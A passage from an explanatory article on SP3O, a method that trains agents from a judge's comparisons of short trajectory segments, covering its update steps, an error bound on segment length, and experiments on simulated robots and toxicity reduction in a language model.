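4. The learner turns the share of votes for the first segment into a difference in return, by reversing the Bradley–Terry formula. If 35 of 50 answers favor it, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.
5. The learner makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to this difference, and those in the worse one less likely.

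All actions in a segment initially get the same credit, so *L* determines how precisely the method can locate a mistake. Step 4 depends on the judge giving inconsistent answers. If all 50 agree, the formula gives an infinite difference, which an implementation has to cap.

SP3O can compare segments with different starts because the pairing is random. A segment that begins close to the goal may win for that reason alone, but this advantage doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it averages out. Assmus, Zhang and Ying prove that comparing segments gives the same policy gradient as the original problem, apart from a constant factor, if the segments come from the current policy and the judge correctly values what follows each segment.

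The second condition requires the judge to consider both the rewards within the segment and those the agent would get afterward. This is less demanding than judging by regret, because the judge has to predict only this agent's future behavior, not a perfect agent's. A judge who did this would also assess the car heading for a wall sensibly.

The segment length therefore involves a tradeoff. If the judge's forecast is off by at most ν and the learner has *N* steps of segments to work with, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

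√(L · ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Longer segments make the forecast less important but leave fewer segments to average. With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps reduces the second term by about a third and more than triples the first. In a test on HalfCheetah with 4,000 repetitions, the best length grew with the number of steps the judge could see.

In their main experiments, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that learn from whole-run comparisons without a reward model, using three simulated robots and 100 repetitions. For the longest runs, SP3O did best on every robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. Its advantage generally grew with the length of the runs, and a whole-run comparison also gives the least information about any one step when runs are long.

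Another experiment trained a language model to produce less toxic text, with sentences as segments and a program as the judge. SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O. When the model wrote longer texts during training, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods slowed down.

We can learn little about human judges from the robot results, for two reasons. First, SP3O's judge saw as many steps as the judges for online DPO and P3O, but it had to answer more questions because its segments were shorter. With ten runs of 1,000 steps, online DPO and P3O compare 45 pairs of runs per update, and ZPG, the third rival, compares 25. SP3O compares 900 pairs with 50-step segments and 9,000 with 5-step segments. At 50 answers per pair, that is 45,000 or 450,000 answers per update. Second, the simulated judge used the rewards that the agent earned after the segment, which a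 person watching a short clip would have to predict.
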